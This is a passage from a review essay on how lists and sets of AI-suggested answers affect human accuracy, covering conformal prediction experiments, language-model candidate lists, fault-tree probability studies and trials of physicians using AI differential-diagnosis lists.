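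Choosing from the list didn't guarantee a correct answer either. When people mislabelled an ordinary photograph, the correct label was among the options shown 60% of the time for those with conformal sets and 80% of the time for those with the top-ten list.

### Two answers from a language model

Sets from a language model often come with an explanation for each answer, which gives people something to check. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They collected 1,886 questions on subjects including graduate-level science, long stories and chatbots that may be deceiving a user. For the 191 questions on which the model was least confident in each area, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. They could search the internet, and they answered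 by choosing an option or typing their own, so the interface was open. The lists had no coverage guarantee.

On the 122 questions held out for testing, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% of the time with the two answers. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time. The lead over the model is less than one question out of the 122, so it is hardly evidence of complementarity. The gain over working alone is large, and it was larger on questions about long stories, where accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%. The researchers think a suggested answer helps here because people then know what to look for in the text.

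Most of the improvement came from questions that the model had answered correctly:

| Model's own answer | Questions | People alone | People with two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain of 5.3 points on the model's errors could be due to chance. These rows also don't separate questions where the list included the correct answer from those where it didn't, because the second suggestion could be correct when the model's own answer was wrong. On the 76 questions the model got wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time and were right in 22.0% of these cases, presumably because they had picked a correct second suggestion. When they rejected the suggestions, they were right 28.9% of the time. Out of every 100 answers, about 13 were correct and from the list, and 11 were correct and from outside it. If people had been limited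 to the list, they would have lost nearly half of their correct answers.

Xu and colleagues also examined questions for which, by their account, neither suggestion was correct. On 18 of these, most people who saw the list still answered correctly. On another 15, most people without the list were right, but most people with it were wrong. Some of these 15 may be flukes, because different people answered in the two conditions and each majority came from only a few answers. The counts also don't give an accuracy rate for questions whose correct answer was missing from the list, because they omit questions that people got wrong both with and without it. They also include five yes-or-no questions, where one of two different suggestions must be correct, so some questions may be misclassified.

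Most people still got 20 questions wrong when one of the two suggestions was correct. On some of the hardest reasoning and science questions, the correct answer was often the second suggestion, and people may have settled on the first.

### Three answers and fewer corrections

An overlapping team, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), tried to stop people from just following the model's top answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, they gave people up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. The candidates appeared in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. The 3,957 questions included whether a chatbot was lying and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

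Raters could apparently answer outside the list, since the paper counts responses "selecting a listed candidate" separately. But many of the questions had only two possible answers. A list with both can't exclude the correct one, though it can still include an argument for the wrong one.

The committees were right 62.5% of the time alone and 61.7% with the list. This small difference hides two much larger ones, shown here per 1,000 questions:

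| Sonnet's own answer | Questions | Committee right alone | Committee right with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **625** | **617** |

The committees corrected 71 of the model's errors with the list, compared with 127 without it. For a company that employs people to catch a model's mistakes, this drop matters more than the eight-question difference in the total.

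The split also raises Kallus's lower limit on counterfactual harm. From the totals alone, harm to the committees' decisions could be as low as 0.8%. But where the model was wrong, the committees lost 56 correct answers per 1,000 questions, so harm is at least 5.6% if the conditions are otherwise comparable. They may not be, because Shi and colleagues ran them as separate studies and have no record of random assignment; they call the comparison observational. Sonnet's own answer in the table also comes from a separate run, so it doesn't always match the favourite on the list.

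Even when the model's ranking was hidden, people who chose a listed answer tended to make the same mistakes as the model. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another listed candidate was correct, only 11% of these people picked the correct one on questions about lying, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user preferred. Random guessing would have been right about half the time on these two-answer questions. The rationales may have revealed the model's preference, or these questions may mislead people and models in the same way.

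One example suggests that the rationales played a part. A chatbot gave a user health statistics that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The correct answer was that this was deceptive, and all three people working alone said so. The list included that answer, but also a rationale for considering the chatbot's statement truthful. Two of the three people who saw the list judged that the chatbot wasn't deceptive.

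Answers missing from the list probably mattered more on a set of factual questions that people answered in their own words. Accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 percentage points with the list. The model wrote the candidate answers without web search, so many may have been wrong. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for lists with and without the correct answer, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from missing answers. The same kind of list raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups differently.

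### Withholding the set from hard cases

If a long or misleading list can leave people worse off than no list, a system could sometimes show none. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) designed a system that leaves some cases entirely to the person and shows conformal sets for the rest.

The remaining sets become shorter because the calibration no longer includes the hardest cases. In the earlier example of nine past lesions, the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of only 25% in one case and 10% in another. Suppose a rule based only on the photograph had sent those two lesions to the doctor without a set. With seven past cases left, the cut-off for 80% coverage is the seventh score, 0.55, so a diagnosis now needs a probability of at least 45% to enter the set, compared with 25% before. The coverage target then applies only to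 lesions that the rule leaves with the model. A lesion like B, whose three leading diagnoses are almost equally likely, would ideally go straight to the doctor.

In Babbar and colleagues' experiments, people were more accurate with these shorter sets than with ordinary conformal sets, and found the shorter sets more useful and the model more trustworthy. People also preferred ordinary conformal sets to a single answer, but Zhang and colleagues note that the difference in accuracy between the two was negligible, with only 15 people in each group.

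These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Cresswell and colleagues point out that the experimenters hand-picked test images for which the model's top answer was wrong or the new method gave shorter sets. The coverage guarantee doesn't hold for images chosen this way, and the gain in accuracy may not carry over to ordinary images. These comparisons of average accuracy also don't show how well people did when a set omitted the correct label.

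Results for the distorted photographs give some independent support for withholding sets. When the sets had 91 labels on average, people did just as well with no aid, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to show no predictions for such photographs. But a system has to recognise these cases without knowing the correct answer. Set length could help identify them, but it misses cases in which the model is confident and wrong.

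### Equal coverage for different groups

A separate cut-off for each group of patients can give every group the same coverage. In a follow-up, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues found that equalizing coverage this way can widen the gaps between groups in how accurate people are when they use the sets.

Suppose the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 94% of patients with light skin and 82% of patients with dark skin. To bring both groups to 90%, the designer has to shorten the sets for light skin and lengthen them for dark skin. The sets for dark skin then omit the correct diagnosis less often, but the doctor has to find it among more alternatives. More patients with light skin get a singleton, the kind of set that helped people most in the earlier trial.

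In the experiment, people's results were much more closely related to set size and the share of single-answer sets than to coverage. The researchers therefore recommend equalizing either average set size or the share of single-answer sets across groups, instead of coverage.

With sets of equal length, the model would still exclude more correct answers in the harder group. The recommendation therefore seems much riskier under forced choice, where the doctor can't choose an answer outside the set. Set length also partly reflects how hard the cases are, and people do worse on hard cases whatever they see, so shortening the sets for a group might help less than the correlation suggests.

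### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared conformal sets with different alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues used lists of three labels that didn't show how confident the model was in a particular case, so the length of a conformal set gave participants new information. Zhang and colleagues compared conformal sets without probabilities to displays that showed a probability beside each label. A participant who saw one label at 95% could accept it, but someone given a set of five had only the order of the labels to help them choose. Hullman and colleagues criticise this lack of guidance in sets without probabilities.

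The tasks also produced sets of very different lengths:

| Study | Possible answers | Model's top answer correct | Answers shown | Effect on people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresswell and colleagues | 10 or 20 | 67% to 91% | 1.7 to 2.5 on average | Better than no aid and than lists of three |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | 0% to 100%, by group | 2.6 to 91 on average | Worse than shorter displays on easy distorted photographs, better on hard ones |
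| Xu and colleagues | Two or more, or free text | 38% | 2 | Better than no aid, about the same as the model |
| Shi and colleagues | Two or more, or free text | 65% | Up to 3 | About the same as no aid, with fewer corrections |

A conformal set can often contain just one or two labels when there are 10 or 20 possible labels and the model is fairly strong. With 1,000 possible labels and a distorted photograph, the set may need dozens of labels to keep its coverage, and people then have trouble finding the correct one. A top-ten list is quicker to read, but it contained the correct label for only 20% of the worst photographs.

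Length doesn't explain why the language-model studies differ, since both used lists of two or three. What people know when the model is wrong explains more. The average effect of a list is

(share of cases where the model is right × change in accuracy there) + (share where it is wrong × change in accuracy there).

For Xu and colleagues, this is 38% × 17.4 + 62% × 5.3, or a gain of about 10 percentage points. For Shi and colleagues, it is 65% × 7.3 − 35% × 16.1, or a loss of about one point. When the model was wrong, people working alone were right on only 19.3% of questions in Xu's study, compared with 36.7% in Shi's, so Xu's participants had fewer correct answers to lose by seeing the list. Part of this difference arises because Shi's figure is for committees, which are usually more accurate than individuals. But individual raters in Shi's study also lost about 13 points on the questions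 the model got wrong when they saw the list, averaged over the eight datasets.

So a stronger model isn't always enough to make a list useful. The model in the later study was right much more often on that study's questions, but the participants also knew more themselves, so they had more to lose by relying on the list. A list should help most when its users know little about the cases the model gets wrong, and specialists may know a good deal about those cases.

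Feedback may matter too. Cresswell and colleagues told participants the coverage and showed them the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how much to trust the sets. A doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and may never find out about a missed diagnosis if the patient goes elsewhere.

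## Psychology experiments on alternatives missing from a list

An "Other" button helps only if the doctor can think of something to enter. On some of the distorted photographs, people did worse with a poor list of ten labels than with no list, although they could search for any other label. In the 1970s, psychologists similarly found that people who looked at an incomplete list of causes gave too little weight to the missing ones, even though they had been told that the list was probably incomplete.

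### The car that would not start

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort possible causes of failure into branches, to estimate how likely a system is to fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how the choice of branches affects people's estimates. One of their trees showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief), with specific causes under them, such as lights left on. A seventh branch was called "All Other Problems".

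Some students saw the whole tree, and others saw a version with three of its six main branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch on the page. If removing branches didn't change what students believed about cars, those who saw the shorter version should have assigned to "other" all the failures they would have assigned to the missing branches.

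*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the averages. The last column here is the actual rise in "other" divided by the rise that should have occurred.

| Who judged the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | Where "other" should have been | Where it was | Share of the missing probability that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
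| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Most of the missing probability went to the remaining branches. For example, the students' estimate for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. A second study produced the same pattern, and people who saw a pruned tree in it also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely.

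The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems too harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to "other", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved only 16%. The groups were small (13 other mechanics judged the full tree), so the difference could be partly luck. But in the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still adjusted too little.

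The benchmark for "other" came from the judgments of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so the comparison tests whether people are consistent but not whether they are right about cars. Naming rare causes in the full tree may also have led people to overestimate some of them.

### Why "other" stays too small

The most obvious explanation is memory. People think of faulty spark plugs when they read "ignition system" but of nothing in particular when they read "all other problems," so they judge the missing causes to be rare.

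Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people may instead redefine the categories that remain. A student who thinks of spark plugs but can't find an ignition branch might count them under "engine". "Other" would then come out too low even though the student hadn't forgotten anything.

People might also assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, and infer that a missing cause doesn't matter much.

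Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, ran an experiment to separate these three explanations. They tested memory separately from probability estimates by having people generate causes of failure, and measured how ambiguous the categories were by having people sort causes into them. To test the inference about the list's author, they varied how credible the cover story for the tree was. Memory was a widespread problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse. People had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility accounted for none of the underestimation of "other".

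Both the causes people recall and how hard it feels to recall them can mislead their judgments. To separate these two influences, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared people who generated more reasons for a failure with people who generated fewer. Those who generated more gave "other" a lower share, the opposite of what we would expect if the number of recalled causes determined their judgments. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In two further experiments, this feeling influenced people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people judged by what they recalled. So telling a novice to list ten more possible diagnoses might make the unlisted ones seem less likely.

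A fourth explanation does not involve a failure of memory. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes that people start by giving every category on the page an equal share and then adjust too little toward what they believe. An equal share is 14.3% on a tree with seven branches and 25% on a tree with four. Pruning should therefore raise "other" a little but leave it far below 46.8%. The students' figure grew by a factor of 1.8 on the first pruned tree, close to the ratio of 25 to 14.3. It grew by a factor of 2.9 on the second, so the match on the first may be a coincidence.

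Across the five studies in that paper, estimates shifted toward equal shares for both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias was weaker when people knew more, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. The paper concludes that memory, ambiguity and guesses about what the experimenter wants can't fully explain the bias. Russo and Kolzow's findings on memory could still hold, since memory and a pull toward equal shares could both affect the same person's estimates.

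### Doctors and unnamed diagnoses

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. The judged probability of a description *A* against an alternative *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)),

where *s* is the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. A vague description such as "something else" usually has less support than its parts would have if someone named them separately.

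Suppose a listed disease has a support of 2, and three unlisted diseases would each have a support of 2 if named. If all four are named, the listed disease gets a probability of 2/8, or 25%. If the other three are grouped as "something else" and that group has a support of only 4, the listed disease gets 2/6, or 33%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They gave 59 hospital physicians at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half of the physicians estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease.

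Physicians gave "none of the above" a probability of 50% with the short list, but the same possibilities added up to 69% with the long list. Most of the difference came from gastroenteritis, which physicians rated at 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. Appendicitis is a textbook cause of this kind of pain, so most of the physicians probably knew of it. They may have thought of it and still given it too little weight because it wasn't on the short list.

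Another of their experiments makes forgetting an even less likely cause. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them for the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

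These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Every physician knows that a patient might live for five years or fifteen, so forgetting doesn't explain the excess. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that naming one stretch of time drew attention to it and away from the others.

Redelmeier and colleagues give several reasons why the effect isn't fully explained by physicians taking the question as a hint that the outcome was fairly likely. The physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. In experiments outside medicine, the effect appeared even when people knew that the experimenters had picked the possibility at random. And when medical students judged the same heart patient, those asked about survival in hospital said 78% and those asked about death said 21%. These add up to 99%, but the total would have been higher if people inflated whatever a question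 mentioned.

In a further experiment, 148 medical students had to decide what to recommend for a woman with lupus (a disease in which the immune system attacks the body) who took steroids and had a fever and a headache. All of them read that many diagnoses were possible. For half of them the sentence named only sinusitis as an example, and for the others it also named four more serious conditions, including an infection inside the skull. Of the students who read the shorter list, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% of those who read the longer one.

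Of these results, this one most closely resembles the effect of a harmful answer set, because a short list changed what the students would do for the patient. It is also the one where a hint is hardest to rule out, because a student who reads about bleeding around the brain in a case description might reasonably assume that the writer mentioned it for a reason.

### Stopping early and bending the evidence

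A doctor may also stop searching before thinking of the missing diagnosis. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998), in *Selective Hypothesis Testing*, describe how people often test one hypothesis at a time and stop at the first one that is good enough, without comparing it with its rivals. A doctor given an answer set might check "mole" against the photograph, find that it fits, and never consider the "Other" button.

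If doctors search in this way, a set that leaves out the correct diagnosis does the most harm when it contains a convincing lookalike. A doctor who finds that nothing on the list fits has a reason to keep looking. The same habit could also cause errors when the correct diagnosis is in the set but a plausible wrong one comes first.

Most of these errors might also occur without a list, since doctors can settle on the first diagnosis they think of. Supporters of lists expect them to prevent this by showing doctors the alternatives, but the measured benefit can be small. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which giving radiologists lists of five diagnoses raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

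A leading diagnosis might also change how a doctor reads later evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a lesion is four times as likely to be a mole as a melanoma, and then hears that it bled last week. If bleeding is three times as common with melanoma, the odds of mole to melanoma should fall from 4:1 to 4:3. A doctor attached to "mole" might decide that the patient scratched it and stay at 4:1. Considering only those two diagnoses, the doctor would then give melanoma a 20% chance instead of 43%.

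The fault-tree experiments and those by Redelmeier and colleagues can't detect this distortion, because people received all their information at once. A test would need to compare how doctors rate the bleeding on its own with how they rate it after seeing a set that starts with "mole". Distortion might explain why two people with the list accepted a rationale for calling a chatbot truthful, while all three people without it saw the deception. But their final answers don't show how they weighed the evidence.

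### From car trouble to answer sets

The fault-tree experiments asked people to divide up probability, while a doctor with an answer set usually has to pick one diagnosis. People can make a large error in the first task without making any error in the second. Students who saw the full tree thought the battery was the most likely cause, and so did those whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Both groups would probably have said "battery" if asked for a single cause. The second pruned tree, which left out the battery, would have been a better test. Nobody asked the students who saw that tree to name the most likely cause, so it is unknown how many would have thought of the battery.

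People don't always change their behaviour when their estimates change. In the first study of *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), breaking a description into its parts raised people's estimates of carbon emissions from travel but had no direct effect on switching from plane to train.

The other large difference is how much was missing. By students' estimates, the removed branches accounted for 39% or 53% of starting failures, and nobody told the students how much had been left out. With 95% coverage, the correct figure for "Other" is 5% on average, so the 14% that students gave it on the first pruned tree would be too high instead of too low.

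The theories also make different predictions here. Support theory predicts that people will give the unlisted diagnoses less probability than if each were named. But if people start by dividing probability equally among the options, a set of three plus "Other" will pull their estimate for "Other" toward 25%. They would then overestimate the chance that the right answer is missing when the set is good and underestimate it when the set is bad. That would loosely fit both the needless departures from the 16-category sets and the overuse of top-ten lists that were mostly wrong, though neither experiment collected probability estimates.

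The inference that Russo and Kolzow ruled out for fault trees, that missing alternatives are unlikely, would be sensible for an answer set. A model leaves answers out because it assigns them low probability, and a doctor who knows the set's coverage is right to take that into account. The inference becomes dangerous when the stated coverage no longer holds.

Stating the coverage may also solve only part of the problem, because a doctor who knows it is 92% still doesn't know which patients are in the other 8%, or what they have. If "Other" opens a menu of four remaining skin diagnoses, the doctor only has to recognise the right one, but with an empty text box the doctor has to recall it while looking at three alternatives. This is one argument for asking doctors for their own answers first.

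## Studies of clinicians given lists of diagnoses

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave physicians a blank answer sheet and showed half of them an AI system's top-ten list of diagnoses as well. The researchers chose the cases so that the list omitted the correct diagnosis in exactly half of them. In most experiments, how often the correct answer is missing depends on the model's output. This study fixed that proportion in advance, so it shows separately how physicians did with and without the correct diagnosis on the list.

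### A list that left out half the diagnoses

The 22 participants worked in general medicine at a Japanese university hospital. Five were interns, eight were residents and nine were attending physicians. Half of them, chosen at random, worked with the list. Everyone read the same 16 case descriptions, which the AI system had written from information that real patients entered before seeing a doctor. The descriptions contained only the patient's history and vital signs. Participants had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

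Most of the missing diagnoses were common diseases. For a 73-year-old woman with a fever and a cough, the list of ten diagnoses left out pneumonia, which most physicians would think of without a computer. For a 68-year-old man with a cough, diarrhoea and little appetite, the list left out a recent heart attack, which is much harder to guess. The correct diagnosis was on the list in eight cases, ranking first in four and between fourth and ninth in the other four.

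| Cases | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 84.1% (74 of 88) | 72.7% (64 of 88) |
| Correct diagnosis missing | 30.7% (27 of 88) | 38.6% (34 of 88) |
| All | 57.4% (101 of 176) | 56.3% (99 of 176) |

(The numbers in the last column add up to 98, not 99. Other totals in the paper suggest that the 64 should be 65.)

Physicians with the list did about 11 points better when it contained the correct diagnosis and about 8 points worse when it didn't. Neither difference is statistically significant. Harada and colleagues planned the study to detect a 15-point gain in overall accuracy, and each comparison uses only half the answers, so the study could easily have missed real effects of this size.

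The two effects differ by about 19 points. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent gives a margin of error of about 18 points, so the difference is barely statistically significant. With 65 correct answers instead of 64, it would fall just short of significance. One or two unusual physicians could also have produced much of the difference, since each physician contributed 16 answers.

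If both effects are real, a list like this raises average accuracy whenever it includes the correct diagnosis in more than about 41% of cases. At 90%, the gain would be about nine points. But physicians might rely more on a list that was nearly always right, and their accuracy might then fall by more than eight points in the cases where it omitted the correct diagnosis.

Physicians without the list also did worse on the cases where it omitted the correct diagnosis. They got 38.6% of those cases right, compared with 72.7% of the others, so the model and the physicians tended to fail on the same patients. This overlap limits the harm from excluding correct answers, but the harm could still be large. If these physicians had been restricted to the list, they would have lost all 34 correct answers they gave in those cases, or 19% of all their answers. Their accuracy could not have exceeded 50%,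 which is lower than they achieved unaided.

### What the physicians wrote down

Harada and colleagues counted two kinds of error among physicians who had the list. In 14 (15.9%) of the 88 answers where the list contained the correct diagnosis, the physician didn't write it down. In 26 (14.8%) of the 176 total answers, every diagnosis the physician wrote was a wrong one from the list. Those 26 were about a third of the group's 75 wrong answers. In the other two-thirds, the physician wrote at least one wrong diagnosis that wasn't on the list.

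Physicians who said they trusted the AI system copied only wrong diagnoses in 19.8% of their answers, compared with 8.8% for those who didn't trust it. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for experience and sex. Experience mattered more, with interns making this error in 25.0% of their answers, residents in 12.5% and attending physicians in 9.4%. The adjusted analysis also found many more such errors among men. However, only eleven physicians had the list, and the three interns among them made 12 of the 26 errors. Neither experience nor trust predicted how often a physician missed a correct diagnosis that was on the list.

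In a later analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), the same team, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, compared every diagnosis the physicians had written with the list. They found that 70.2% of the diagnoses written by physicians with the list were on it, compared with 55.1% of those written by physicians who never saw it. This shows that a doctor can agree with a model without following it. The researchers attribute the difference of about 15 percentage points to the list. They had not planned this comparison before the trial.

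| Physicians | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without | Diagnoses on the list, if they saw it | Diagnoses on the list, if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 47.9% | 37.5% | 79.3% | 52.5% |
| Residents | 62.5% | 64.1% | 69.9% | 54.6% |
| Attending physicians | 59.4% | 57.5% | 63.7% | 56.4% |

The interns followed the list most and may have gained most from it, though their gain in accuracy could be due to chance. For attending physicians, even the change in what they wrote was too small to be statistically significant.

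In the eight cases where the list lacked the correct diagnosis, only a diagnosis from outside the list could be right. Over 88 answers, physicians with the list wrote 107 outside diagnoses, while those without it wrote 149. About a quarter of these were correct in each group (27 of 107 and 34 of 149), so the list doesn't seem to have made the physicians' own ideas worse. It seems to have lowered accuracy because its diagnoses took up some of the three places on the answer sheet, so physicians wrote fewer of their own.

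Physicians could have omitted the unlisted diagnosis even if they had thought of it. Both groups filled more than 90% of the available places, so a physician might have ranked the right disease fourth. The list also affected second and third diagnoses more than first ones. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave missing causes too little probability, whereas here physicians may have left out the missing diagnosis partly for lack of space. An answer sheet with six places might have reduced these omissions.

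How physicians used the list may also explain some of the difference between interns and their seniors. Most residents and attending physicians said they came up with their own diagnoses before checking the list. Most interns looked at it soon after reading the case. Making their own diagnoses first may have protected the seniors as much as their knowledge did, and the study can't separate the two effects.

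Some participants said they had felt that the list was wrong in certain cases. They took 84.1% of their diagnoses from the list when it contained the correct one and 56.1% when it didn't. Among physicians who never saw the list, the share of diagnoses that were also on it fell by a similar amount, from 70.9% to 39.9%. Most of the apparent skill at spotting a wrong list therefore probably came from physicians already being more likely to think of other diagnoses in those cases.

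### Skin complaints and diagnostic puzzles

Larger studies had more statistical power, but they didn't control how often the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. In *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (Way, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners reviewed 1,048 past cases with photographs. Each clinician reviewed every case once, and an AI tool suggested diagnoses for about half of them. With the tool, the physicians' agreement with a panel of three dermatologists rose from 48% to 58%, and the nurse practitioners' rose from 46% to 58%. The tool added only five to seven seconds to a typical review.

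A panel's opinion can be wrong, so the cases with a biopsy are a useful check. For these cases, the study measured whether clinicians correctly classified the lesion as malignant, precancerous or benign. The tool improved nurse practitioners' results by eight percentage points and physicians' by three, though the physicians' gain could be due to chance. These averages are good evidence that suggestions can help clinicians who aren't skin specialists. But they combine cases the tool got right with cases it got wrong, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the tool's list leaves out a melanoma.

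In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a language model that Google had adapted for diagnosis. They used 302 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series that publishes difficult cases with their confirmed diagnoses. Twenty experienced specialists in internal medicine took part, with two reading each case. Both first listed three to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet search and medical references. The other had the same resources and could also question AMIE, usually starting by asking for its ten most likely diagnoses.

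| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis anywhere on it | Correct diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians before any help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Clinicians after searching | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Clinicians after using AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

The paper also gives 36.1% as the result for clinicians without AMIE's help, and the counts of changed lists explain why this differs from 33.6%. Clinicians who used AMIE added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of 62 cases, or about 21 percentage points, so they must have started at about 31%. Clinicians who searched added it in 37 cases and dropped it in 12, a net gain of about eight points, so they must have started at 36.1%. The average of the two starting points is 33.6%. AMIE's lead over search in the final lists, about seven points, understates how much more the clinicians who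 used AMIE improved, because they started lower.

This advantage almost disappeared for the clinicians' leading diagnosis, which was correct in 25.2% of cases after they used AMIE and 24.3% after they searched. AMIE mainly helped them add possibilities further down the list, which grew from an average of 6.4 diagnoses to 7.6. These additions are valuable if a doctor goes on to test for each possibility, but less so if the doctor treats the patient for the first diagnosis listed.

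The harm seems to have been small. AMIE's list lacked the correct diagnosis in 125 cases. Even if all 11 dropped diagnoses came from those cases, the clinicians lost a correct answer in only 9% of them. Clinicians who searched also dropped correct diagnoses about as often. The study's design probably helped, because the clinicians had already written down their own ideas and could list up to ten diagnoses, so they didn't have to remove any to add AMIE's suggestions.

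The clinicians also did not use everything the model offered. AMIE alone included the correct diagnosis in 177 cases, while clinicians using it did so in 156. If AMIE suggested the same diagnoses in conversation as in its own list, the clinicians left out a correct one at least 21 times. The scoring rule gave credit if any of ten diagnoses was correct, so a clinician could have done better by copying AMIE's list. That makes the rule a poor guide to decisions in a clinic, where the doctor often has to choose one diagnosis.

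AMIE used a language model from 2023, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. The 2023 version of *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* also cautions that real patients rarely arrive with such a complete and coherent description, and that the series favours rare conditions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employed all of its authors.

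A trial with real patients was less encouraging. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without software that suggests possible diagnoses. The University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses* reports that the trial included 1,204 patients and that the software did not prevent misdiagnoses. Gains and losses could still have cancelled out, as they seem to have done in the study by Harada and colleagues, where the overall difference was small.

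### Five diagnoses or one with reasons

Spitzer and colleagues compared a list with other ways of presenting a language model's advice. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist assessed 20 cases, for 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed a single diagnosis in their own words, so those with advice had an open interface.

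The advice came from GPT-4, in a version from early 2024 that is much weaker than current models. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups:

| Advice | Radiologists | Model's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | +2.5 points |
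| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was also significantly larger than the gain from the list, by 9.7 points. Specialists showed a similar pattern on cases from their own field, gaining about 13 points from reasoning and about 4 from the list.

One case shows how the formats could differ. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it and tumours throughout her body. The correct diagnosis was melanoma that had started in the eye. The list included metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, a non-cancerous inflammation, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, but not melanoma. The step-by-step advice linked the blind eye to the tumours elsewhere and gave melanoma as the diagnosis.

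The correct diagnosis came first on the list in 13 of the 20 cases and second in three, and the list omitted it in the other four. It never came third, fourth or fifth, so a list of two would have contained it just as often, with three fewer wrong diagnoses to consider.

#### Following a wrong first diagnosis

The researchers also measured how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the list, they compared the radiologist's answer with the first of the five. The ranges here cover advice with correct and incorrect explanations:

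| Advice | Same diagnosis when the model was right | Same diagnosis when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the model's wrong answer just as rarely as those who saw step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps radiologists notice the model's errors, but these figures don't suggest that it helped them reject wrong advice. It may have helped them accept correct advice. Radiologists who saw a list gave its wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often.

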